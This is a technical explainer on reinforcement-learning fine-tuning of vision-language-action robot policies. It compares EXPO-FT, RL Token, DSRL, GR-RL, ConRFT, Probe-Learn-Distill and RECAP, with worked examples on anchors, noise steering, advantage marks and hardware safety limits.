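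Training used at most 10 minutes of online robot data per task and no human interventions. The robot had to balance a ping-pong ball on a plate, pick a block off a rotating plate, take an object from another moving arm, and kick a ball past a moving defender in table soccer. Average success rose from 12.5 out of 30 after SFT to 29 out of 30.

Only part of that gain came from reinforcement learning. SFT with real-time chunking scored 18 without any learning on the robot. Ordinary EXPO-FT, which learns but ignores the delay, scored 18.8. Combining EXPO-FT with real-time chunking raised the score to 25, and editing actions using the latest observation added the last four successes. Ignoring the delay therefore lost much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. It also made the motion worse, since ordinary EXPO-FT can pause between chunks at this control rate. When the researchers made the other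 arm pass the object faster, versions without the real-time changes got worse, while Real-Time EXPO-FT stayed close to 100%.

The same comparison also tested RLPD, the algorithm behind HIL-SERL, without a VLA policy. It averaged 4.5 successes out of 30, with none on the rotating block or the moving arm. It probably failed because 10 minutes is too short to learn these tasks from scratch. Slow reactions can't be the cause, because its small actor responds almost immediately. In ten simulated tasks with a budget of 100,000 steps, RLPD averaged 81.4% without any delay, and Real-Time EXPO-FT averaged 96.2% despite a four-step delay in its base policy. The base policy in these simulations was not a VLA policy but a smaller network trained on a million recorded steps.

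In two of the real tasks, the edit policy and critic received tracking data as well as camera images and the robot's own position. The data gave the position and velocity of the ping-pong ball in one task and of the defender in the other. The critics of the reinforcement learning baselines received the same data, so the comparison remains fair, but a robot without such tracking might react less well.

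A human supervisor can also do less when a task is fast. Luo and colleagues had already trained the Jenga whip without human corrections, which they judged impractical for that task. People need about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, which is longer than the delay that Real-Time EXPO-FT was built to handle. A bad kick is over by the time an operator notices it, so an emergency stop can only prevent the next one. During the movement, the edit bound limits how far the robot departs from the VLA policy's proposal. The Stanford group set this bound to 0.05 for the kick and 0.1 for the other three tasks, and for the rotating block they also barred edits from changing the hand's rotation. These limits do not prevent a dangerous movement that the VLA policy itself proposes.

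## RL Token and DSRL: keeping exploration close to a frozen policy

EXPO-FT keeps training the whole VLA policy while the robot practises, so the proposals it edits keep changing. Other systems freeze the policy before reinforcement learning begins and train a much smaller model alongside it. This saves computing time and gives the learner a fixed reference. An engineer can run the frozen policy on any camera image and measure how far the robot's command differs from the policy's output. RL Token penalises the learned action for its distance from the frozen policy's proposal. DSRL is stricter, since it allows only movements that the frozen policy can generate.

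### How RL Token compresses the policy's features

Xu and colleagues designed RL Token for tasks in which the VLA policy completes most of the task but fails at the final step, which requires millimetre precision. For each task, they collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.6}$ on them, and then froze it.

A network that has to learn from minutes of robot data must be small, and it needs a short description of the scene as input. The VLA policy already contains a good description, but a long one. Its last layer holds one vector of features for each piece of the camera images, $z_1, \dots, z_M$. RL Token squeezes these into a single vector:

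1. Append one extra, learned vector to the list of features.
2. Pass the list through a small encoder network and keep only the output at the position of the extra vector. This output is the RL token, $z_{\text{rl}}$.
3. Train a decoder to rebuild the original features one after another, each from the RL token and the features before it.

The training loss is the reconstruction error, where $\hat z_i$ is the decoder's attempt at feature $i$:

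$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ro}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big\|\,\hat z_i(z_{\text{rl}}, z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}) - z_i\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

The decoder can do well only if the RL token carries information that the preceding features don't supply. This stage uses no reward, so the bottleneck keeps whatever helps to rebuild the features, whether or not it matters for the task. It still seems to keep enough information for the task, since throughput on the Ethernet task fell by half when the group replaced the RL token with the output of an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

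### An actor that edits the proposal

The actor and critic start with random weights. For most tasks, each has two layers of 256 units, about the size of HIL-SERL's actor. Both receive the RL token and the robot's position and velocity. The actor also receives the first ten commands of the chunk that the frozen policy just proposed. It outputs its own version of those ten commands, 140 numbers for two arms, and the computer adds a little random noise before the robot executes them.

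Feeding the VLA policy's proposal to the actor gives it a good starting point and also lets it build on the different movements the policy can produce. The small actor outputs one average with a fixed spread, so it can't represent several distinct movements itself, but it can edit whichever one it receives.

The actor minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-Q_{\psi}(x, a_{1:C}) + \beta\,\big\|a_{1:C} - \tilde a_{1:C}\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

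where $x$ is the RL token together with the robot's position and velocity, $a_{1:C}$ is the actor's chunk of $C=10$ commands, and $\tilde a_{1:C}$ is the VLA policy's proposal. The first term favours chunks with a high estimated value. The second is the anchor, and its weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the proposal. (In EXPO-FT the same letter stood for a hard limit on the edit.)

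Because the actor receives the proposal and is penalized for deviating from it, it may learn to copy it. This is most likely early in training, when the critic's estimates are still uninformative. To discourage copying, Xu and colleagues use *reference-action dropout*. They replace the proposal in the actor's input with zeros for a random half of the training examples, so the actor must learn to produce a sensible chunk from the scene alone. The penalty still compares the actor's output with the real proposal. When the robot runs, the actor always receives the proposal.

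The penalty for a deviation depends on how the actor spreads it across commands. Each command in this system moves the arm by a small amount relative to its current position, so ten changes of 0.1 in the same direction shift the arm about as far as one change of 1.0, but their total squared penalty is ten times smaller. The anchor therefore discourages sudden jerks much more than it does a steady push to one side. Deviations can also accumulate from chunk to chunk, because the VLA policy makes each new proposal from wherever the arm has ended up.

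When an operator takes over to correct the robot, their commands replace the VLA policy's proposal in the replay buffer, so for those moments the penalty pulls the actor towards the operator's actions.

### What the anchor does to a wrong estimate

Suppose the action is a single number, a sideways shift of a plug in millimetres. The VLA policy proposes 0 mm. The critic's estimate peaks at 4 mm and falls away as $-(a-4)^2$. With an anchor weight of 3, the actor maximises

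$$-(a-4)^2 - 3a^2$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(a-4) - 6a$, to zero gives $a = 1$, so the actor moves a quarter of the way to the action with the highest critic value, $a = 4$.

If the critic is badly wrong and its estimate peaks at 40 mm, the same calculation again moves the actor a quarter of the way, to 10 mm. When the plug is already touching a port, a 10 mm shift could bend the contacts. This kind of soft anchor reduces the effect of the critic's errors but sets no upper limit on it.

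The actor's distance from the proposal would be capped if the critic's estimates had to stay within the range of possible returns. With a single reward of 1 for success, the true value of any action lies between 0 and 1, so an actor could gain at most 1 by leaving the proposal. The penalty for leaving is $3a^2$, so the actor would never move more than about 0.58 mm. Xu and colleagues train their critic by ordinary regression, which doesn't confine its output to that range, although they take the lower of two critics' estimates when computing targets.

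The penalty also acts only during training. It shapes the actor's weights on situations in the replay buffer, but it doesn't check commands before they reach the motors. In an unfamiliar situation, the actor may depart further from the proposal than the formula would lead one to expect.

The anchor clearly helps learning, though. Setting $\beta$ to zero on the Ethernet task reduced performance more than any other change the group tried. Keeping the penalty but removing the proposal from the actor's input slowed learning and sometimes produced degenerate behaviour early in training. That version eventually performed as well as the full system, but the robot failed considerably more often while learning.

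### Four tasks and their last few seconds

All four tasks end in a tight fit. The robot drives a small M3 screw with an electric screwdriver, threads a zip tie through its locking slot, plugs in an Ethernet cable, and plugs a charger into a power strip. The screw task is the hardest because the screw may not stand upright, and because the screwdriver's tip is 10 centimetres from the gripper, so a small rotation of the gripper causes a larger error at the tip.

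RL Token trains only on the critical phase of a task. The base policy picks up the objects and brings them into position, and an operator decides when to hand control to the learned actor. Someone also has to judge each trial and correct the robot if necessary. After training, the VLA policy can be fine-tuned to predict when to hand over control, so that the finished system doesn't need an operator to do it.

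Training took 400 to 1,000 trials per task, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. Afterward, the robot completed the critical phase up to three times faster. Success on screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet and charger tasks, where the base policy was already fairly reliable, training mostly improved speed. When the robot performed the whole task from its home position, success was lower because grasping mistakes carried over, but Xu and colleagues still report improvements of 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie.

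Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that training on the Ethernet task took two hours and produced 15 minutes of robot data, with resets and other overhead taking up the rest. The median trial lasted 228 timesteps (4.6 seconds at 50 commands a second) under the base policy, 146 (2.9 seconds) when a person steered the robot, and 66 (1.3 seconds) after training. Half of the trained policy's trials were faster than every human demonstration in the dataset. Xu and colleagues report that the mean number of steps fell by a factor of two. The median fell further, probably because a minority of trials still took much longer.

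This speed shows how much new behavior a soft anchor allows. Imitating the same operators would be very unlikely to produce it. DAgger, which fine-tuned the VLA policy on the interventions from the same training runs, matched RL Token's success rate on this task but gained much less speed.

HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task with the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues ran it at 50 commands a second instead of the original ten, and without the box that normally limits its workspace. At that rate, it has to learn which of hundreds of commands mattered from a single reward at the end. RL Token also could not reliably match the base policy when they made it output one command at a time. HIL-SERL's failure is therefore better evidence that action chunks help than that pretraining does.

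### DSRL: learning which noise to use

With the camera image held fixed, a flow-matching policy always turns the same noise into the same movement. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to improve a policy without changing any of its weights. Ordinarily the computer draws the noise $w$ from a Gaussian distribution. In DSRL, short for diffusion steering via reinforcement learning, a small actor chooses it:

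$$w = \pi^{\mathcal{W}}(s), \qquad a = \pi_{\text{dp}}(s, w)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{dp}}$ is the frozen diffusion or flow policy and $\pi^{\mathcal{W}}$ is the actor. The learning algorithm treats the frozen policy as part of the environment. The actor picks a noise vector and eventually receives a reward, so any standard RL algorithm can train it without passing gradients through the steps that turn noise into movement. The algorithm doesn't need access to the frozen policy's weights either, so a laboratory could steer a policy that a company offers only as an online service. The method wouldn't work if the diffusion policy injected fresh randomness at each sampling step, so Wagenmaker and colleagues sample deterministically.

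Exploration then means trying different noise, so the robot tries one plausible movement after another.

Many noise vectors produce almost the same movement, especially where the demonstrators all did the same thing. One version of DSRL takes advantage of this by training two critics. The first learns the value of real movements from the robot's experience. The second learns the value of noise vectors by running them through the frozen policy and scoring the resulting movements with the first critic, which takes no robot time. In a simulated assembly task, this halved the number of samples needed. The real-robot experiments used a simpler version whose critics evaluate only noise vectors.

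| Task | Frozen policy | Before | After | Trials on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cube in bowl | Diffusion policy from 10 demonstrations | 2/10 | 9/10 | about 40 |
| Turn on toaster | $\pi_0$ | 5/20 | 18/20 | 80 |
| Put spoon on plate | $\pi_0$ | 15/20 | 19/20 | 65 |

With so few test trials, luck could explain the gain on the spoon task but not the gain on the toaster task. Nobody corrected the robot during these runs. On the cube task, RLPD learned from the same ten demonstrations and scored 0 out of 10, both with and without human corrections. Forty trials is very little training for a method without a pretrained policy, so this result is better evidence that DSRL learns quickly than that RLPD can't learn the task.

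### When steering has nothing to steer towards

Wagenmaker and colleagues state that the frozen policy must be "steerable", meaning that some choice of noise produces behaviour that solves the task. A success rate alone doesn't show that a policy is steerable. Suppose a policy turns on the toaster in five of twenty trials. If the outcome depends on which noise was sampled, an actor can learn to pick noise that works every time, but if it depends on where the toaster stood, there may be no noise that works for the other positions.

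In simulation, steering worked with small and large policies, and with policies trained for a long time on the same data. Learning was slower when the base policy's demonstrations came from inexperienced operators, but it soon caught up. So the quality of the base policy mattered less than whether it contained some successful behaviour.

This helps explain why DSRL did well in its own paper but no better than SFT in the EXPO-FT comparison. On Xu and colleagues' Ethernet task, DSRL succeeded about as often as RL Token because the base policy could already insert the plug, but DSRL remained much slower. If every movement the frozen policy can generate resembles a careful demonstration, choosing among them won't produce a fast insertion.

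DSRL can also plateau because it fails to find better movements that the frozen policy can already produce. *FlowDAgger* (2026) shows this in simulation. It adapts a frozen policy, GR00T N1.7, by learning noise from a scripted expert's corrections, and compares this with DSRL, which learns from the task reward alone. After 50 trials, DSRL levelled off about 25 percentage points lower, even though both methods used the same frozen policy. DSRL had only one bit of reward per trial to guide its search over the 5,280 noise values for each chunk. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) addresses the other problem, a frozen policy with too narrow a range of movements, by letting the learner adjust the policy's hidden features as well as its noise.

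### Noise that the policy never saw

DSRL's frozen policy learned to turn Gaussian noise into movements, but the actor can choose noise that a Gaussian would practically never produce. This casts doubt on the claim by Wagenmaker and colleagues that, by construction, the policy will output something resembling its training data whatever the actor chooses. The case for DSRL as a cautious method depends on that claim.

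*LoRN* (2026) explains why this problem grows with the size of the noise vector. The length of a Gaussian vector with $N$ entries is close to $\sqrt N$, with a relative standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2N}$. That is 13% for a small policy with 28 noise values and 0.1% for a model with 506,880, so the larger model's training included almost no noise vectors that were a little longer or shorter than usual.

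For $\pi_0$, a chunk of 50 actions with 32 values each needs 1,600 noise values. When these are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the noise vector has a length of about 40, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. DSRL makes the search manageable by choosing 32 values and repeating them 50 times. Even if those 32 values came from the same Gaussian, the standard deviation of the full vector's length would rise to about 5, and a learned actor may choose values that are far from Gaussian. Since DSRL improved $\pi_0$ on a real robot, the policy evidently tolerates some unusual noise. How its movements degrade as the noise becomes more unusual has to be measured for each policy, and is best tested slowly on a robot.

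### Lacing a shoe with GR-RL

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GR-RL*, include a guard against such noise. Their group at ByteDance taught a two-armed robot to thread a shoelace through the eyelets of a shoe. Adding random variation to the position of the wrist hardly ever leads to success at this task, because the lace has to hit a hole to within millimetres. They therefore explore through the noise, using a network with 51.5 million weights that minimises

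$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-Q(o,\ell,s,\epsilon) + c\,\max\!\big(\tfrac12\|\epsilon\|^2 - \beta,\;0\big)\Big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $o$, $\ell$ and $s$ are the images, the instruction and the robot's state, and $c$ is the weight of the penalty. Noise costs nothing until half its squared length exceeds the threshold $\beta$, and the price rises from there. This is again a soft anchor, but it ties the learner to familiar *noise* and leaves it free to choose among the movements that familiar noise produces. The penalty applies only to noise that is too long. By the argument of *LoRN*, noise close to zero is just as foreign to a large policy, and it passes free of charge.

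GR-RL's critic also outputs a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, so its estimates cannot fall outside the range of possible returns. A conventional critic trained on the same data severely overestimated values early in the task.

Much of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning on the robot. Imitating all demonstrations gave a success rate of 45.7%. The group then used the critic to find and remove moments when the operator made a mistake, such as missing an eyelet, which raised the rate to 61.6%. Adding mirror images of the data raised it to 72.7%. Online learning then raised it to 83.3% after roughly 120 trials, in addition to the 673 the group had already collected to prepare the critics.

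During the first of those online updates, the success rate fell before it recovered. The frozen policy still generated every chunk, so a learner can make the robot worse just by choosing badly among movements the policy can already produce. Li and colleagues also report that behaviour drifted during online training. They suspect that the noise network is too small, or that the reward is too sparse to show which noise choices mattered.

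### What ConRFT and Probe-Learn-Distill train

Two further systems freeze part of the VLA policy, or freeze it for part of the time.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ConRFT*, keep the image encoder and the backbone and train only the part that produces actions. Its loss adds an imitation term to the critic's estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{Q}$$

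Chen and colleagues reduce $\beta$ and raise $\eta$ when the robot starts practising. The imitation term pulls towards actions recorded in the buffers, which include demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own earlier trials, rather than towards the original VLA policy. Across eight tasks, average success rose from 39.4% to 96.3% after an average of 49 minutes of online training, with an operator ready to intervene. HIL-SERL reached 31.9% with the same number of trials. Chen and colleagues say that training from scratch also led to more collisions, particularly early on, but they give no counts.

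*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Probe-Learn-Distill, which freezes the VLA policy and trains a small residual actor to add a correction to each command. A cap limits the size of the correction and changes on a schedule. The method does not penalize large corrections within the cap, a choice intended to make the result less dependent on the quality of the base policy. In simulation, performance dipped at first because the corrections led the robot into worse states. After the residual actor is trained, the VLA policy is fine-tuned on the actor's successes by SFT.

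On a real arm, both the residual actors and RLPD, the comparison method, learned peg insertion and cube pick-up within two hours and without human corrections. Xu and colleagues could not get Probe-Learn-Distill to learn their Ethernet task, and they attributed the failure to the method correcting one command at a time.

| System | What learns from reward | What keeps exploration close |
|---|---|---|
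| RL Token | Small actor that edits chunks | Penalty on distance from the proposed chunk |
| DSRL | Small actor that chooses noise | Every chunk comes from the frozen policy |
| GR-RL | Network that chooses noise | The same, plus a penalty on unusually long noise |
| ConRFT | The VLA policy's action decoder | Imitation of recorded actions |
| Probe-Learn-Distill | Small actor that corrects commands | Cap on the size of the correction |

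### When the frozen policy is wrong

To compare these limits using the plug example, suppose a noise-steered policy can only produce shifts between −1 and 1 mm, whatever noise the actor chooses, while a bounded edit, as in EXPO-FT, can be at most 2 mm.

| Critic's estimate peaks at | Soft anchor | Edit of at most 2 mm | Noise steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm |
| 40 mm | 10 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm |

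If the frozen policy's proposal of 0 mm is correct, noise steering looks safest, because the critic's mistake can move the action by at most 1 mm. But suppose the camera has shifted since the demonstrations and the port is at 4 mm, with a tolerance of 1 mm either way. The critic that peaks at 4 mm is now right, but none of the methods in the table inserts the plug. With the soft anchor, the robot keeps pressing the plug against the rim, 1 mm from where the VLA policy would have pressed it.

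With the soft anchor, the actor can still reach a working correction if the critic's estimate falls steeply enough away from the right answer, which may happen as failures accumulate. If the estimate becomes nine times as steep, the actor maximises $-9(a-4)^2 - 3a^2$, which gives 3 mm, and the plug goes in. But the anchor also yields to a steep critic that is wrong. If the critic's peak were falsely at 40 mm, the same steepness would move the actor to 30 mm. Noise steering can't get the plug in at all in this example, however many trials end against the rim.

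In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, policies fine-tuned on human demonstrations of the cube task often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. The demonstrations didn't include this situation, so the policy had no example to imitate, and anchoring a learner to the policy's proposed actions would have kept it close to the push that caused the jam. Probe-Learn-Distill runs the base policy for a random number of steps, then hands control to the residual actor, which has to recover from whatever state the robot is in. After SFT on these recoveries, the policy picked up the cube in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 10 of 30 with additional human demonstrations and 16 of 30 with data from RLPD. The robot learned to recover because its training included the base policy's mistakes, so a physical arm had to make some of those mistakes during data collection.

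Even when the frozen policy proposes a good action, RL Token's penalty, like EXPO-FT's edit bound, limits the robot's commands but not the force it applies. The robot learned to press and wiggle on the Ethernet port with the penalty in place.

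## π*0.6 and RECAP: learning from batches of deployment data

RL Token and DSRL freeze the VLA policy and train a small model beside it. Physical Intelligence's RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), introduced in November 2025, instead retrains the whole VLA policy, but only between batches of several hundred trials. Amin and colleagues used RECAP to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a version of $\pi_{0.6}$, on whole jobs rather than their last few seconds. The robot folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes in a factory and made espresso on a commercial machine.

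One round of RECAP works as follows:

1. The robot runs the current policy on the task, in some trials with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes.
2. People label each trial as a success or a failure.
3. The group trains a *value function* on all the data so far. This network estimates how far the robot is from finishing.
4. The value function's estimates determine whether each recorded action counts as better or worse than a threshold.
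5. The group retrains the VLA policy on all the data, good and bad, with that mark as an extra input. When the new policy runs, the input is always "better".

Physical Intelligence also applies steps 3 to 5 before the robot attempts any task, using tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on structured exploration for VLA policies, describes RECAP as *offline* reinforcement learning, meaning the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset rather than while the robot is moving.

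### A reward that counts time

The reward depends on the label and on how long the trial took:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

RECAP doesn't discount future rewards, so the return at any point in a successful trial is minus the number of steps remaining. A failure adds the large penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$.

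The size of this penalty determines how much risk is worth taking to save time. Suppose that $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 1,000 and the robot sends 50 commands a second. A careful movement always leads to success in 400 more steps, for a return of −400. A hasty one takes 300 steps but fails with probability $p$, for an average return of $-300 - 1000p$. The hasty movement has the higher return whenever $p$ is below 10%, so the robot should accept almost one extra failure in ten to save two seconds. That may be reasonable if a failure means a badly folded shirt, but not if it means a cracked coffee grinder. Within a task, minor and serious failures would receive the same penalty.

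The value function has a similar architecture to the VLA policy but a smaller backbone, with 670 million weights compared with the policy's 4 billion. Because tasks differ in length, Amin and colleagues scale the returns by each task's maximum episode length, so that values lie between −1 and 0. The network divides this range into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The value is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities.

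The value function is trained to predict the return that followed in the recorded trial. Unlike EXPO-FT's critic, it doesn't learn from its own estimates, so overestimates are less likely to spread. Amin and colleagues concede that their estimator is less optimal than an off-policy critic, but they found it simple and highly reliable.

The value function is needed because a mistake can cause a failure much later. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. A robot that grasps the portafilter at the wrong angle may later struggle to lock it into the machine. A good value function should drop at the grasp, so that training discourages the bad grasp as well as the failed insertion.

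### Calculating an advantage

RECAP estimates an action's advantage as the reward collected over the next $N$ steps, plus the value of the state at the end, minus the value of the state at the start:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's observation at step $t$ and $V$ is the value function. Amin and colleagues look 50 steps (one second) ahead when improving a policy with data from the robot.

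Take a short task with a maximum length of 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. On the scale from −1 to 0, one second costs 0.05. If the value is −0.40 before the action and −0.30 a second later, the advantage is

$$-0.05 + (-0.30) - (-0.40) = +0.05$$

A value of −0.40 corresponds to 8 seconds of remaining work, and −0.30 to 6 seconds. The robot spent one second and came two seconds closer to finishing, so it gained one second, or 0.05 on the value scale.

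RECAP then compares the result with the task's threshold. A threshold of 0.03 would give the action a positive mark, while 0.08 would give it a negative one even though it went better than the value function predicted. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round of trials is marked positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered this share to about 10%, because training on careful demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. A positive mark therefore means the action was good relative to the rest of the data, and the threshold can rise as the robot improves.

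Human corrections always get a positive mark, whatever the value function estimates. This assumes the corrections are good, which Amin and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

### Using the mark to improve the policy

The mark enters the VLA policy as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the policy generates its actions. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big]$$

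where $\ell$ is the instruction, $I_t$ is the mark and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term teaches the policy to imitate the data as a whole, and the second to imitate the good or bad part of it on request. In practice, the group leaves out the mark at random 30% of the time instead of tuning $\alpha$. A flow-matching policy can't readily compute the probability of a movement, so its usual squared error stands in for the logarithm.

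An invented example shows why this kind of imitation can improve a policy. Suppose a robot folding a box flap pushes it from above in 80 of 100 trials and sweeps it from the side in the other 20. If 20 of the 80 pushes and 15 of the 20 sweeps are marked positive, sweeps make up 43% of the 35 positive examples. A policy that receives "Advantage: positive" will therefore sweep about twice as often as before, even though it was trained only by ordinary imitation.

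Amin and colleagues compared this approach with two others on the T-shirt task, using the same robot data for all three. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly and gives little weight to bad ones, achieved a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. The other method was a variant of PPO, a widely used algorithm that directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. It was stable only with very small updates, and it performed poorly. Neither method improved much on the SFT policy, while RECAP achieved by far the highest throughput.

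### Shirts, boxes and espresso

The experiments used two stationary arms with simple grippers and three cameras. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit and human raters judged the result good enough. The table shows how much data the group collected on each task.

| Task | Time limit | Trials without corrections | Trials with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | none |
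| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds |
| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |

This is much more robot time than EXPO-FT's 19 minutes per task. If every box trial took the full ten minutes, one round would take 160 hours, spread over three robots. However, the group collected the box data in the factory where the robots were deployed, so successful trials also produced boxes.

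Compared with SFT alone, RECAP more than doubled throughput on the varied laundry and espresso tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the group measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 trials per round without human corrections. The first round raised success above 90%, and the second mostly made the robot faster, with throughput rising 50% overall.

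Box assembly improved less smoothly. Its success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell in the first round before rising in the second. Throughput depends on both success and speed, so the robot must have slowed down in the first round. For example, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time and takes four minutes per trial makes 9 boxes an hour. If success rises to 75% but each trial takes six minutes, it makes only 7.5. Amin and colleagues say that such a long task needs more data before throughput improves significantly. They report a twofold improvement in the second round, but it's unclear whether they are comparing it with the starting policy or with the first round.

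The group also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the SFT policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 trials each, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone, without human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous trials and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. The 97% result is therefore weak evidence that a robot can correct such a mistake without human help.

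The finished espresso policy ran for 13 hours straight, but Physical Intelligence's announcement shows the robot making drinks between 5:30 a.m. and 11:30 p.m., a span of 18 hours. In both accounts, the robot did not damage itself or the coffee machine badly enough to end a long day's work. This shows that the trained policy was durable in use, but not how hard the 843 espresso trials during training were on the equipment. Amin and colleagues thank technicians for maintaining and repairing the robots, but they don't report how many repairs training required.

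### Exploration without added noise

RECAP's policy is fixed during each batch, so it can't respond to a failure in that batch by trying something new. Its actions vary only because the flow-matching process starts from random noise. Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy", meaning the robot mostly does what already looks best. They rely on this random variation and on human interventions to find new solutions. They consider this reasonable when the initial policy already behaves sensibly.

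In the flap example, RECAP could make the sweep more common, but it would have no direct way to discover a third technique that never appears in the data, because no positive example would show it. The network might still generalise from a similar movement on another task, or an operator might demonstrate the technique during a correction. A learner like EXPO-FT can find such a technique by editing the commands, though some of those edits will be bad.

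Greedy exploration adds no random changes to the policy's movements, so collecting data should be no rougher on the hardware than using the same policy for ordinary work. If the base policy is safe enough to run for a day with a person watching, it should be safe enough to collect data for a day under the same supervision. But the next version will more often make the movements that were marked positive, so it may be rougher.

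Each retraining starts from the pretrained checkpoint, the weights saved before the robot practised the task, rather than from the previous round's policy. Amin and colleagues found that this helps avoid drift, the gradual build-up of unwanted changes over several rounds. A bad update doesn't stay in the weights, but its effects can remain in the dataset, which includes trials from all earlier versions. If the robot has learned to tug at a stuck sheet of cardboard, and tugging is marked as positive, retraining from the old checkpoint will teach it to tug again.

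RECAP uses imitation to keep the new policy close to its training data, rather than penalizing distance from the original policy's proposal as RL Token does. The robot's own trials enter the dataset between rounds, so the behavior the policy is kept close to changes over time, as it does in EXPO-FT.

### Faster movements and unmeasured force

As in the cable task, the reward has no separate term for force or damage, and the policy's inputs don't measure force. Suppose the robot can lock the portafilter gently in three seconds or slam it into place in two. If both result in a good cup of coffee, slamming it has the higher return.

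Rough movements lower the value when they visibly undo progress. In one laundry trial, the left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt that the robot had already folded. The value function's estimate dropped, although the robot recovered and completed the task. If the swing had missed the shirt, it would only have delayed the robot.

The success label can also include some kinds of damage. For the espresso task, dropping the portafilter or spilling coffee counts as a failure. In the Robotics: Science and Systems 2026 version of the paper, Amin and colleagues list box damage among the criteria raters use for box assembly. The policy can therefore learn to be gentler from trials in which it crushes a box. It can't learn to reduce gradual wear on a motor or grinder from these labels if every trial still succeeds.

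The 10% threshold for T-shirts and shorts favors speed more strongly. Only actions with the highest advantages are marked positive, and for a policy that rarely fails, these are mostly the ones that save the most time. Some will save time by avoiding hesitation, which is harmless. Others may involve faster swings or harder pulls on the fabric. Measuring joint speed and motor current before and after training would show which kind became more common.

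Speed also limited human supervision on this task. Amin and colleagues collected no corrections because the policy had become nearly as fast as the expert operator, which made it hard to correct.

### When strong guidance makes the robot aggressive

The same model can generate actions with or without the mark, and comparing the two makes it possible to exaggerate the difference. The technique is called classifier-free guidance. At each step from noise to movement, the computer calculates one velocity without the mark, $v_{\text{plain}}$, and another with a positive mark, $v_{\text{positive}}$, and combines them:

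$$v = v_{\text{plain}} + \beta\,(v_{\text{positive}} - v_{\text{plain}})$$

With $\beta = 1$, the default in the experiments, this is the policy with a positive mark. A larger $\beta$ shifts the policy further in the same direction. In the flap example, the corresponding formula for probabilities would raise the share of sweeps from 43% at $\beta=1$ to 69% at $\beta=2$.

Amin and colleagues warn that high values of $\beta$ can push actions towards the edge of what the policy has learned and produce "overly aggressive motions". Suppose the hand's speed is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 centimetres a second in all the data and 22 in the positive examples, and a standard deviation of 4 in both. Guidance then raises the mean by 2 centimetres a second for each unit of $\beta$. At $\beta = 2.5$ the mean is 25, a speed that is still common in the data. At $\beta = 10$ it is 40, five standard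 deviations above the original mean. The robot has almost never moved that fast, so its training data provide little evidence about what will happen.

Raising the threshold is a more cautious way to get a similar effect. If the threshold selected actions purely by speed, the fastest tenth in this example would average about 27 centimetres a second, and the robot or an operator would already have carried out all of those movements. Amin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the threshold and add moderate guidance, such as $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5, where it helps.

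Strong guidance also skips a useful test because it raises the share of sweeps to 69% immediately. If the positive rates for pushing and sweeping stayed the same, a second round trained only on fresh trials would reach the same share. But the robot would first have spent a round sweeping 43% of the time, during which any problems with the movement could have appeared.

### Checking a policy before its release

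If a policy changes only between batches, engineers can test each version before deploying it. They can run it slowly, measure its contact forces, compare it with the previous version, and go back to that version if the new one is worse. They can't do this for every version of a policy that updates after each trial, so the robot also runs the worse versions, as it did early in GR-RL's online training.

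Testing can miss unsafe motions because a fixed policy still generates different movements from different noise. If a policy makes an unsafe motion once in 200 trials on average, a test of 100 trials has a 61% chance of missing it. Withholding a worse policy can also slow learning, because RECAP's second round learns from trials by the first round's policy. In the box task, that policy was the slower one. If the factory had rejected it for its lower throughput, the group would have needed to collect the next batch another way.

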